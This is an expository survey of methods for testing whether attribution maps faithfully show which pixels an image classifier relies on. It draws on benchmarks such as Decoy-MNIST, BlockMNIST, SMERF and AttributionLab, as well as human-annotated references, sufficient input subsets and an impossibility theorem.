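When the top of a 4 nearly closes, it is hard to say how much evidence for "9" the image contains, or whether a map that highlights such evidence is right. Researchers can avoid this problem by building images in which only certain pixels can indicate the label. A map that highlights other pixels is then wrong, and nobody has to decide what the evidence should look like, as people do when they draw an outline around an object.

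The four-pixel classifier is already a model whose answer is known. Its score for "1" is 1 + c, so we can tell from the formula, without erasing any pixels, that a map of this score is wrong if it colours a, b or d.

A trained network doesn't come with such a formula. Planting a cue in the training images makes the cue useful, but the network may still learn to ignore it or to use it along with other features. A constructed test therefore depends on evidence that the network uses the intended pixels and no others.

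### A grey square in the corner

The simplest construction adds a cue to ordinary digits. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, called their version Decoy-MNIST. They put a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels in a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, the square's shade gives the digit away:

shade = 255 − 25 · digit

A 0 comes with a square at full brightness, and a 9 comes with a nearly black square, with a brightness of 30. The shades are random in the test images.

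A small fully connected network got 96% of ordinary MNIST test digits right. On Decoy-MNIST it reached 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the test images, so it had learned to rely on the square. The gradient and LIME both revealed this, for example by highlighting the square in an image of a 7 that the network labeled "3".

But a network that read only the square would score about 10% when the shades are random, so this network, at 55%, was still using the digit. Decoy-MNIST can therefore expose a map that misses the square, but it gives no reason to penalise a map for highlighting the digit as well.

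Other papers use the same name for different datasets. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes a version with a square in each of the four corners, which cut accuracy from 98.7% to 72.5%. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), the decoy is a coloured block next to the digit, and the two randomly swap places. The 2023 paper gives this difference as the likely reason its results disagree with earlier ones.

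Ross and colleagues also show why you can't tell from a network's accuracy which cue it uses. They made colour images of 5 by 5 pixels in two classes. In one class, the four corners were always the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row always differed from each other. In the other class, neither was true. A network can classify every image correctly using either rule alone. According to both the gradient and LIME, the network learned the corner rule every time, but it switched to the top-row rule when the researchers penalised large gradients at the corners.

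Grading the second network's maps on whether they highlighted the corners would have rejected the faithful ones. But the evidence for which rule each network had learned came from the maps, so it can't be used to check them. Testing the networks on images that satisfy only one of the rules would show which rule each had learned without relying on the maps.

### Making the planted cue necessary

A network trained on Decoy-MNIST doesn't need the square, because it can predict the label from the digit alone. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, prevent this by first scrambling the labels. With two classes, they keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A classifier that uses only the original image can then be right at most max(r, 1 − r) of the time on average. After scrambling the labels, they add a cue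 that matches the new label.

With r = 0.5, the original image doesn't help predict the label, so accuracy well above 50% must come from the cue. The probability of getting 95% of 200 test images right by guessing is below 10⁻⁴³.

The researchers did this with photographs of easily confused bird species. The cue was a watermark, a blur, some noise, or a change in brightness or hue. They trained 100 networks, and 70% of them passed 95% accuracy on test images. For those networks, they measured the share of the attribution that fell in the region where the cue could appear:

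share = (sum of |score| inside the region) / (sum of |score| over the whole image)

A good map should have a share close to 100%. None of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. A random map would get 40%.

The region includes places where a cue could have appeared but didn't, because a network can use the cue's absence as evidence. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A network could label an image negative because the top is empty, and a map that highlights the empty top would be correct. The methods were often better at detecting the presence of a watermark than its absence.

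Zhou and colleagues also checked an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background matched the label perfectly. A network trained on it was highly accurate when shown the background alone, the animal alone, or both. The dataset's creators were therefore not justified in arguing that a correct map should show only the background.

The same method would make Decoy-MNIST a much stricter test. If every digit got a random label before the square was added, no network could get much above 10% accuracy without using the square.

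Even then, the guarantee covers only accuracy. An attribution map explains the network's score, and a pixel outside the region can raise or lower that score without ever changing the label.

### BlockMNIST

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built the test in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* from MNIST digits. They wanted a test with known answers because retraining a network after removing pixels can't show which pixels the original network used.

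A BlockMNIST image is 56 pixels high and 28 wide and consists of two blocks stacked in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The null block contains a square with two diagonals, whatever the label is. This design imitates photographs, in which objects appear in different places and the rest of the picture also has edges.

The researchers trained a fully connected network and ResNet18, a convolutional network with 18 layers. Both reached 99.99% accuracy on test images. To check that the networks relied on the digit, the researchers set every pixel in the null block to zero. The predicted label stayed the same for almost every image.

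The gradient maps still highlighted both blocks. To measure this, the researchers took the k pixels with the largest gradients and computed the fraction that lay in the null block, averaged over the test images. A lower fraction is better. They plotted it over a range of k for ordinary networks and for adversarially trained ones, which learn from images altered slightly to cause mistakes. The fraction was far larger for the ordinary networks. Maps of the adversarially trained networks showed the digit and left the null pattern dark.

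Shah and colleagues call their explanation feature leakage. The digit is sometimes on top and sometimes on the bottom, so the network has to respond to digit strokes in both places. The gradient for one image then also marks where the digit appears in other images.

They tested this with a second dataset, BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always on top. Gradient maps of ordinary networks now highlighted the digit and suppressed the null pattern. These networks classified every image correctly with the digit on top but only about 55% with the digit on the bottom, so they had learned to rely on the top position. The results were similar for 2s against 4s, for 3s against 7s, and for all ten digits.

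Integrated gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion also highlighted the null block on BlockMNIST, and LRP on ResNet18 sometimes highlighted only the null block. On BlockMNIST-Top, all of these methods highlighted the digit, though LRP on ResNet18 still highlighted the null block too.

The paper also contains a proof for a simplified dataset in which each input is a row of d blocks. One block from the first half, chosen at random, contains a signal that is positive for one class and negative for the other. Every other block contains only faint noise. For an extremely wide network with one hidden layer, some classifier that separates the classes by the largest possible margin has a gradient of the same size on every block in the first half and zero on the second half. Its gradient therefore shows which blocks can contain the signal, but not which one does in a given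 input.

For example, in a noiseless task with ten-number inputs, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) belongs to the positive class, and changing the 1 to −1 would make it negative. The sign of the sum of the first five numbers classifies every input correctly. The gradient of that sum is 1 at all five positions, while gradient times input is 1 at the third position and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying by the input singles out the third position because the others are 0, but it can't rule out the null block in BlockMNIST because that block contains ink.

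The gradient maps of BlockMNIST may not be wrong. The gradient describes what would happen if the image changed, and drawing a digit in the null block might well change the label. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this reading but reasonably argue that the gradient misleads anyone who wants to know which part of the given image matters.

It works less well for occlusion. If occlusion highlights the null block, either covering the null pattern moved the score or the colour scale exaggerated tiny differences. The check with the blanked null block doesn't show which, because it covered only labels.

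A network could check both blocks for a 1 and output "0" if neither contains one. For an image of a 0, the absence of a 1 in the null block would then be part of the evidence, yet blanking that block wouldn't change the label, because an empty block doesn't contain a 1 either. Under the rule of Zhou and colleagues, attribution to either block would be legitimate, because a digit can appear in either. BlockMNIST is strong evidence that these maps fail to show where the digit is, but weaker evidence that they misrepresent what the network computes.

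### Testing one object at a time

A more thorough check compares images that differ in a single object. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) built the SMERF benchmark on such comparisons. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and has up to three white objects at random positions on a black background: a letter, a large box and a small box. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, which makes 12 combinations.

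The researchers choose a rule, such as "label 1 if both boxes are present", and train a network on images labeled by that rule. They test it on new images showing every combination of objects. Near-perfect accuracy on every combination confirms that the network's answers follow the rule, including when a single object appears or disappears. Decoy-MNIST and BlockMNIST have no comparable check.

They used seven rules: two simple ones, in which the label depends on one object, and five complex ones. In one complex rule, the large box decides the label if the small box is present, and the letter decides it if the small box is absent. For each map, they computed the shares of attribution on the relevant and irrelevant objects. They counted a method as successful on a combination if the relevant objects got more than half of the attribution.

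Most methods passed on average under the simple rules, except the gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvnet and guided backpropagation. But the maps got worse as more objects appeared, even when the extra objects had no effect on the label. A version of DeepLIFT was the only method that succeeded on every combination under both simple rules.

Under the complex rules, the average share on the relevant objects was mostly below half. Only a version of LRP succeeded on every combination under a complex rule, and only for the two-box rule. Integrated gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a person could not have told from its maps which rule the network followed.

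These results matter for digits because telling two digits apart can depend on several strokes together. SMERF, which uses printed letters on a black background, is also closer to notMNIST than the other constructions here, although it includes only A and B. Kim and colleagues found that photographic backgrounds made the maps even worse, so tests on a plain black background probably overstate how well attribution methods work.

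### Mosaics and cut connections

All the tests so far require training a special network, but image mosaics can test an existing one. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) used mosaics of four photographs, two from the class whose score the map explains and two from other classes. The original mosaic score, by Arias-Duart and colleagues, is the share of positive attribution that falls on the two matching photographs. A random map gets about 0.5.

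Fresz and colleagues added scores that also use negative attribution. These scores count negative attribution on a photograph from another class as correct and positive attribution there as an error. On a broad set of mosaics, they measured how much of the attribution on the photographs from other classes was correctly negative. No method they tested on the ResNet50 network reached an average share of 0.6.

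Testing with mosaics relies on each photograph containing evidence only for its own class. That is a reasonable assumption for tabby cats and sports cars, but much less so for Bernese and Greater Swiss mountain dogs, where scores were far lower. A low score doesn't show whether the map was wrong or the network really detected evidence for one breed in a photograph of the other. A mosaic of digits would have the same problem, since most of a 3 is present in an 8. A map can also get a perfect score by colouring just one pixel in the right photograph, as Fresz and colleagues point out.

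*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) solves the first problem by cutting connections inside the network. In its DiFull test, each of the four photographs passes through the convolutional layers separately and gets its own output. The other three photographs have no path to that output, so any attribution they receive must be wrong. The bottom right photograph belongs to the same class as the top left one, to catch methods that highlight a class's features even when the output doesn't depend on them. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the connected photograph, and an even spread gets 0.25.

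Gradient-based methods scored almost perfectly, occlusion did well, and RISE was noisy. Grad-CAM wrongly highlighted both photographs of the same class because it averages gradients over the whole grid before it builds the map.

The toy classifier shows why RISE gives credit to pixels that don't affect the score. The score s1 depends only on c. RISE gives each pixel the average score over the random masks that keep it. If the masks keep each pixel of the clean 7 with probability one half, that average is 2 for c and 1.5 for each of the other three pixels. So c gets only 31% of the attribution, even with unlimited masks.

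DiFull is good at catching definite errors, but passing it is weak evidence that a method is accurate. Gradient methods can hardly fail, because the gradient at a disconnected pixel has to be zero. When Rao and colleagues left the connections in place, most of the same methods spread their pixel-level attribution almost evenly over all four photographs. Some of that spread may have been correct, because every photograph could then influence the score.

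### Setting the weights by hand

DiFull establishes which pixels can't matter, but not which of the connected pixels do matter. Finding that out requires knowing what the network computes, so Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) wrote the network themselves in *AttributionLab*.

They first showed why designing the data isn't enough. They trained a network on images with objects in the centre and at the edge, all of which were meant to matter. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but their test showed that it used only the objects at the edge. Scoring maps against the intended answer would therefore have penalised a map that correctly ignored the centre.

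The hand-built network receives an image with patches of several colours on a plain background and names the colour that covers the most pixels. Its first layers detect exact colours. For a pixel with red, green and blue values r, g and b, the detector computes

match = max(0, R(r) + G(g) + B(b) − 2)

where R, G and B each equal 1 if the value is exactly right and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 only when all three match. Later layers count the matches for each colour, and the counts are the label scores. Every patch pixel adds exactly 1 to its colour's count, so all patch pixels matter equally. After the softmax, pixels of the winning colour count for the label and pixels of the other colours count against it. The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, so it has the form of an ordinary convolutional network.

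With aᵢ for a pixel's attribution, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and gᵢ for its known answer, the scores are

precision = Σ|aᵢgᵢ| / Σ|aᵢ|

recall = Σ|aᵢgᵢ| / Σ|gᵢ|

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A method passes if its F1 is at least 0.5, which is a lenient threshold. In the toy example, the choice between "7" and "1" depends on pixels a, b and d. Integrated gradients for s7 gives (1, 1, 1, 0), which wrongly includes the stem (c) and omits the blank spot (d), but it still passes with an F1 of 0.67. A map that highlights every pixel equally would pass whenever more than a third of the pixels matter.

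Several well-known methods still failed in some settings:

| Method | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, occlusion | Baseline equal to the background colour | Pass |
| Integrated gradients, occlusion | Black baseline | Fail |
| DeepSHAP | Ignoring signs | Pass |
| DeepSHAP | Positive or negative scores separately | Fail |
| LIME | Regions from the SAM segmentation model | Pass |
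| LIME | Regions from the Felzenszwalb algorithm | Fail |
| Grad-CAM | Positive scores only, blurred answer | Pass |

DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but often gave neighbouring pixels of the same colour opposite signs. LIME scores whole regions instead of pixels, so its result depended on how an algorithm had divided the image.

The baseline result is the most relevant to MNIST. AttributionLab's images have a background value of 20 out of 255 in each colour, and using a baseline of 0 instead made integrated gradients fail. MNIST's background is exactly black, so the usual black baseline avoids this mismatch. But the result doesn't show that black is the right baseline for digits, because the gap on the left of a 3 contains evidence and AttributionLab's background never does.

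A known answer can also be used to check other tests of attribution methods. Zhang and colleagues ranked attribution methods by F1 and compared that ranking with those from three other tests. The rank correlations were 0.42 for insertion, 0.61 for deletion and 0.81 for sensitivity-n. They then made the network respond unpredictably to colours it wasn't designed for, to imitate how trained networks react to strange images. The correlations fell to 0.02, 0.47 and 0.65.

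Designing a network so that its answer is known makes it less realistic. Trained networks don't usually count exact colour matches, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one. They therefore treat a failure as informative and a pass as inconclusive. A method that is claimed to work on any network should work on this one, but success here doesn't guarantee success on a digit classifier.

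### Maps that follow whatever stands out

Suppose a network does use a planted cue and the map highlights it. The map could still be right by accident, if it would have highlighted anything so conspicuous. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark. They trained networks in three settings:

- In the confounded setting, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it was informative.
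- In the balanced setting, half of each had it, so by itself it said nothing about the label.
- In the last setting, no training image had it.

To check what the networks had learned, the researchers measured AUROC, the chance that a network ranks a random dog image as more dog-like than a random cat image. The confounded networks scored 0.92 on confounded test images but 0.79 on balanced ones, so they relied on the watermark. The balanced networks scored about 0.89 on every kind of test image.

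The researchers then made maps with five methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP. They divided the average attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. In all three settings, this ratio was around 2 for test images with the watermark and around 1 for those without it. If the maps reflected what a network had learned, the ratio should have been much higher for the confounded networks. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45 to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether the training had been confounded or balanced explained only 2 to 3%.

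An edge filter that never used the network produced similar maps. The researchers also reversed the way the images were stored, so that dark pixels had high values and light ones low values. The pictures looked the same and the networks did about as well. But for integrated gradients and one version of LRP, adding the watermark now usually lowered the attribution in its area.

A bright watermark on the map is therefore almost no evidence about whether the network learned to associate it with dogs, which is a problem for anyone who uses maps to discover shortcuts. The maps may still have been faithful, though. The AUROC of networks trained without watermarks dropped from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 on balanced ones, so the watermark affected their output, and a faithful map might well show it. The balanced networks are a fairer comparison because their AUROC barely changed, although the scores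 of individual images may have changed.

Clark and colleagues warn that benchmarks whose planted answers stand out may make attribution methods look better than they are. Decoy-MNIST probably has this problem, since its cue is a solid square in a normally empty corner, which a map could find by following brightness alone. Training a second network on squares with random shades and comparing the maps would test for this. If the square is highlighted just as strongly for the second network, highlighting it for the first doesn't show that the method detected what that network relies on. The faint squares that accompany 8s and 9s would also make a harder test than the bright ones that accompany 0s and 1s. Zhou and colleagues had already found that SHAP detected watermarks better when they were more visible, though people most need help finding the subtle ones.

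BlockMNIST is harder to pass by chance of brightness, because the null pattern is as conspicuous as the digit, so a map that simply follows bright strokes will colour both and fail. In BlockMNIST-Top, the null pattern is just as bright as in the original dataset, but most methods left it dark once the digit had a fixed position. This is some evidence in favour of the maps, because they must have depended on what the network had learned. The exception was LRP on ResNet18, which still coloured the null pattern.

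## When people supply the right answer

BlockMNIST and AttributionLab are designed so that researchers know which pixels should matter. Ordinary handwritten digits don't come with that information, but almost anyone can say what makes a 7 a 7. Researchers can therefore use human judgement to mark the pixels that should matter, then score each attribution map by how well it matches the marks.

It makes sense to let people supply the right answer because they are the ones who read the maps, and an accurate map that nobody can read is of little use. Colin, Fel and colleagues, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, give the extreme example of a full list of a network's parameters, which is completely faithful but far too complex for any user. Digits also suit human judgement better than most images do. Two doctors may disagree about which part of a scan shows a disease, but people learn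 the digits as children and largely agree about their bars, loops and gaps. And when a classifier gets 99% of digits right, it's a fair guess that it relies on something like the shapes people rely on. If a map then shows specks in the margin, the attribution method is more likely to be at fault than the network.

### Counting ink

The easiest reference map to make counts every inked pixel as right and every empty pixel as wrong, so it needs no annotators. An attribution map's score is the share of its attribution that falls on ink. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, notes that earlier studies similarly counted the pixels inside an object as right, but argues that nobody can guarantee the model ignores the background.

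On the toy 7, a map gets a higher ink score for highlighting the stem, even though the stem did not affect the choice between "7" and "1". It gets a lower score for highlighting the blank spot, which did affect that choice.

Some methods also can't fail this kind of test. If the software stores the black background as 0, gradient times input puts all of its attribution on the ink, even for a network with random weights.

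### Annotated digits and the pointing game

An annotator can improve on an ink mask by including blank areas that matter, such as the gap at the top of a 4. The pointing game is a common way to score a map against an annotated region. It counts a hit if the map's highest-scoring pixel lies in the region or within a set tolerance of it, and a miss otherwise. The score is hits / (hits + misses).

Wang and Wang (2021), in *Self-Interpretable Model with Transformation Equivariant Interpretation*, played this game on an annotated version of MNIST. They were testing SITE, a network that produces its explanation as part of its prediction. For each image, SITE generates ten prototype images, one per digit. It multiplies each prototype by the image, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products to get the score for that label. The products themselves are the map. Wang and Wang compared it with six standard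 methods, applied both to SITE and to an ordinary network. These are the hit rates on digits in their normal position:

| Method | On SITE | On the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| SITE's own map | 99.96% | – |
| Guided backpropagation | 88.25% | 99.90% |
| Linear approximation | 83.81% | 98.56% |
| Grad-CAM | 81.38% | 80.62% |
| Gradient | 77.41% | 95.40% |
| Excitation backpropagation | 47.16% | 99.79% |
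| Deconvnet | 31.28% | 65.53% |

On randomly rotated and shifted digits, SITE's own map still scored 99.93%, while guided backpropagation applied to SITE fell to 46.64%. Wang and Wang take the gap as evidence that SITE's explanations are better.

SITE multiplies by the image to produce its map, so an empty pixel scores zero and the highest-scoring pixel is almost certain to be inked. If the annotations follow the strokes, a near-perfect score is almost automatic. Wang and Wang don't explain how they made the annotations or how much tolerance they allowed. Tolerance matters a lot in a 28-by-28-pixel image, where a margin of a few pixels can cover much of the digit.

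The result for guided backpropagation is a better reason to distrust the game. On the ordinary network, the method missed about one digit in a thousand. But it separated digits poorly when Shrikumar and colleagues tried to turn one into another, and it gave nearly the same map for a right and a wrong label in Deng and colleagues' tests. The comparison is loose because the networks differed, but the pattern makes sense, since a method can reliably point at the digit without showing what decides its label.

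The game's result can also depend on how the map is displayed. In the gradient map of s7 for the toy 7, the highest signed value is on an inked pixel, so the map scores a hit. If the software drops the signs, the −3 at the blank spot becomes 3, the largest value on the map, and the same gradient scores a miss.

Researchers still use the pointing game. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) report a 71% improvement over the strongest competing method when they apply this test to brain scans. They treat the annotations only as a proxy, because an outline shows where the tumour is, not what the model used. They therefore report deletion and insertion scores separately, and accept that a map can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

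No one seems to have annotated notMNIST letters in this way. Annotators would probably also disagree more about its more unusual fonts than about handwritten digits.

### A vote among methods

Tan wanted to find the best uniform grey to use as a baseline for integrated gradients. The candidate is the grey that maximises the entropy −Σ p·log p of the classifier's output, which means that the probabilities are spread as evenly as possible over the ten digits. To check whether this baseline gives better maps, Tan compared them with a reference produced by a vote among attribution methods instead of by annotators.

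The reference map combines 17 methods from four families: gradient methods, Taylor decompositions, versions of LRP and versions of DeepLIFT. Each method's weight comes from its score on a simple pixel-removal test. Adding the weighted maps makes pixels with the same sign in most maps stand out, while pixels with mixed signs cancel out.

Tan took 100 test images for each of four networks, tried every grey in the valid range as the baseline, and used rank correlation to measure how well each resulting map agreed with the vote. For two networks, the grey whose maps agreed best was almost the same as the grey that left the classifier most uncertain. Tan chose the other two networks because the grey that left them most uncertain was far from zero. For those networks, the grey whose maps agreed best moved in the predicted direction but didn't fully match.

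The match shows only that this baseline brings integrated gradients, itself one of the voting methods, closer to the others. Voting cancels errors when the methods make them independently, but these methods are closely related. Ancona and colleagues proved that some versions of LRP, DeepLIFT and gradient times input are identical on certain networks. In Tan's results for a fully connected network, the two versions of DeepLIFT have the same mean, median and variance to three decimal places, so the vote probably counts the same result twice.

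In the toy example, integrated gradients and Shapley values for s7 both give (1, 1, 1, 0), and one-pixel occlusion gives (0, 0, 1, 0). Averaging the three equally gives (0.67, 0.67, 1, 0). The stem scores highest even though it had no part in the choice, and the blank spot gets zero from every method. Adding more methods with a black baseline wouldn't change that.

### What the network needs to see

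A person can explain what makes a 7 a 7 but can't check which of the 784 pixels a particular network used. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, developed a way to ask the network. A sufficient input subset is a smallest set of pixels that keeps the probability of the label above a threshold when average values replace all the other pixels. The search works as follows:

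1. Replace the one pixel whose loss lowers the probability least, and repeat until no original pixels are left.
2. Put pixels back in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until the probability reaches the threshold. These pixels form one sufficient subset.
3. Remove that subset from the image and search again, until the remaining pixels can't reach the threshold.

The first search takes about 300,000 runs of the classifier on an MNIST image. It has to continue to the end because the probability can fall below the threshold and then recover as more pixels disappear. This happened with one image of a 9, and continuing the search revealed a much smaller subset. The method doesn't guarantee the smallest possible subset, but removing any pixel from a subset it finds lowers the probability below the threshold.

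Carter and colleagues ran this search with a threshold of 0.7 on two MNIST networks, a convolutional one with 99.1% test accuracy and a fully connected one with 98.3%. They then grouped the subsets for the digit 4 by the positions of their pixels. The convolutional network mostly needed short connected strokes that covered a small part of the digit, while the fully connected network needed pixels scattered all over it. Most groups came entirely from one network, and a subset that was enough for one network was typically not enough for the other.

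Both networks give the same 4 the same label but rely on different pixels, so a single human drawing of "what makes this a 4" can't be the right map for both.

Carter and colleagues also tested human annotations directly, but on text. They used a network that predicted how well a reviewer would rate a beer's aroma, and some reviews in which people had marked the sentences about aroma. When the network was given only those sentences, its prediction sometimes stayed about the same but often changed. In one review it fell from 0.93 to 0.63, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same test would be easy to run on MNIST by keeping the annotated pixels, masking the rest and checking whether the label stays the same.

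Photographs give a more extreme result. Carter, Jain and colleagues, in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, kept 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 photograph, chosen by the same backward search, and set the rest to zero:

| Network | Accuracy on full images | Accuracy on the chosen 5% | Accuracy on a random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
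| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

Four people who tried to classify 100 of these sparse images got 19.2% right on average, while people get about 94% of the full photographs right. The researchers use the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to a person. They warn that an attribution method designed to match human expectations would hide this problem and lead users to believe that the model works as intended.

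The sparse pixels may contain real information about the photographs, or they may only exploit quirks of one network. They transferred badly to a second ResNet18 trained in the same way, which classified only 25.8% of the first one's sparse images correctly. But networks trained from scratch on sparse images reached 92 to 95% accuracy on new sparse images, compared with 50 to 54% with random pixels, and the researchers conclude that the patterns are valid signals in the data. That conclusion may be too strong. A network that had seen the whole photograph chose which pixels to keep, so their positions could reveal its answer, like the secret code between Merlin and Arthur.

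The gap between people and networks is probably smaller for digits. Many of the convolutional network's subsets for MNIST are recognisable pieces of strokes, while the subsets for CIFAR-10 look like scattered dots. A human reference map is therefore still a guess about the network, but a more reasonable one on MNIST than on photographs.

### Two pixels and several fair answers

Suppose we knew everything about the network. We still might not be able to write down the one true map. In the toy classifier, where ink on either bar pixel earns the full 2 points, there are several reasonable ways to credit a and b:

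| Question about a bar pixel | Credit for a | Credit for b |
|---|---|---|
| How far does s7 fall if only this pixel goes? | 0 | 0 |
| How far does s7 rise if only this pixel is added to a black image? | 2 | 2 |
| What does it add on average, over all orders? | 1 | 1 |
| Is it in a smallest set that earns the bar's points? | 2 or 0 | 0 or 2 |

Every row is correct, and the classifier's formula doesn't determine which one is the explanation. Sufficient input subsets avoid part of this problem by not giving each pixel a single score. With black as the filling and a threshold of 0.7, the search returns {a} and {b} as separate subsets, which shows that each is enough on its own.

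Researchers also disagree about what a map should describe. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* proposes a formal definition under which scores are valid only if they come from unaltered data similar to the classifier's training data. LIME does not meet this definition, and neither do Shapley values estimated by mixing pixels from different images. The paper concedes that such methods describe how the model behaves on any possible input, but argues that this information has little practical use.

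Its own method, DFAX, measures how common a pixel's value is among images that the classifier gives the same label, then subtracts how common it is among all the others. DFAX needs only the classifier's predictions on a dataset, so two networks that agreed on every image's label would get identical maps, even if they relied on different pixels. The two MNIST networks in the sufficient-subset experiment were both right on over 98% of test images, so DFAX would produce very similar maps for them. The maps may describe well how 4s differ from other digits, but they would leave out the difference between the networks.

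### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit that applies to some of the most popular methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The method is complete, in the sense that its scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline.
- The method is linear, meaning that the map for a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their maps.
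- The class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

Under these assumptions, using the method's scores to infer how the model behaves can be no better than random guessing. This includes common tasks such as predicting the effect of small changes to the input, checking whether a model relies on a spurious feature, and working out what a person should change to get a different decision.

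A single pixel can show how this can happen. Suppose one model's score rises steadily from 0 with no ink to 1 with full ink, while another's rises from 0 to 2 at half ink and then falls to 1 at full ink. Both scores change from 0 to 1, so a complete method gives the pixel 1 point in both models. But removing a little ink from the full pixel lowers the first score and raises the second, so someone who sees only the 1 point can't tell which will happen.

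The theorem shows that these methods can fail, but not that they fail on every network. They may work much better on a trained digit classifier than on the worst model in its class. In the patching test of Eckstein and colleagues, integrated gradients did much better than random maps on MNIST, so its scores contained information about those networks. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that break its assumptions, though this doesn't make those methods reliable. One-pixel occlusion, for example, isn't complete, because its scores for the toy 7 add up to 1 while s7 changes by 3.

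The theorem also doesn't rule out learning about a model in other ways. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that once someone has defined the task, running the model repeatedly can work better than a complex attribution method. In the toy example, integrated gradients gives d a score of 0, but running the model once with d filled in shows that ink there would change the label.

### Do maps help people predict the model?

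Defenders of human judgement can reasonably reply that people can use a map and then show whether they understand the classifier any better, without having to supply the right map.

Colin and colleagues ran such a test with 1,150 people recruited online, and analysed about 240 for each of three tasks. Each participant saw five images with the model's prediction for each and, in most groups, an attribution map. The participant then had to predict what the model would answer on seven new images. This happened three times, with new training images each time. The researchers hid the maps during the tests, because a map that simply spelled out the model's answer would otherwise get a perfect score. Their measure after K training images is

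Utility-K = (accuracy of people trained with maps) / (accuracy of people trained without maps)

A value above 1 means the maps helped. A control group saw maps of whatever stood out in the image, made without the model. In the first task, the model told huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, it distinguished two plant families by their leaves. The third used photographs of two kinds of fox that a standard network often confused. These are the overall scores:

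| Map shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly improved people's predictions of the model's output on the huskies, in the statistical sense. After the last training session, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted the output correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen no maps. On the leaves, the statistically significant gains came from the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and no method helped with the foxes.

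Good deletion scores didn't predict which maps would be useful. On the two tasks where maps helped, some of the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image affect the model's output, but not which features of those parts matter. If both foxes have highlighted ears, the reader still doesn't know whether the model is using their shape, color or some other feature.

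Asking people to predict the model's output is fairer than asking them to draw the answer, because the model's own predictions decide who is right. But the score still depends on the reader as well as the map, so a faithful map scores low if it is too complicated for untrained participants. The results also vary a lot between tasks, so it is risky to extend them to digits. Maps that show where the model looked but not what it saw there may be less of a problem with digits, because a highlighted stroke shows its own shape. But a digit classifier is almost always right, so a participant could predict its output well just by reading the digit. In the husky and fox tasks, the researchers dealt with this by making sure the model was wrong on half the images. Few MNIST digits would be suitable for such a test, because a classifier with 99% accuracy makes only about 100 mistakes on the test set.

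### Matching the test to the question

If several maps can be right, the reader's question should decide which one to test for. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, sort questions in two ways. A question can concern one answer ("why a husky?") or a comparison ("why a husky and not a shih-tzu?"), and it can concern a single class or a group such as dogs. They propose four scores, each for a different kind of question:

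- "Why a sports car and not a convertible?"
- "Why a sports car and not any other car?"
- "Why a car?"
- "Why a car and not a truck?"

Each of the four scores is computed by blackening the highest-ranked pixels, from the top 10% to the top 90%, and tracking the probabilities of the labels named in the question. For "why a 7 and not a 1?", the first score would be the area under the curve of P("1") − P("7") as the pixels that favour "7" over "1" are blackened. With only two labels, this is equivalent to the deletion test because the probabilities add up to 1. With ten digits, the two tests can differ. If blackening changes the predicted label from "7" to "2", P("7") falls but P("1") doesn't rise, so the score increases less than it would if P("1") also rose.

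The researchers tried ten attribution methods on three collections of photographs, adapting the methods to each question where they could. What a map should show depends on the question, but on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, five methods ranked in nearly the same order on the score for comparing two classes as they did on deletion. Iterated integrated attributions, which extends integrated gradients to the network's inner layers, came first on both.

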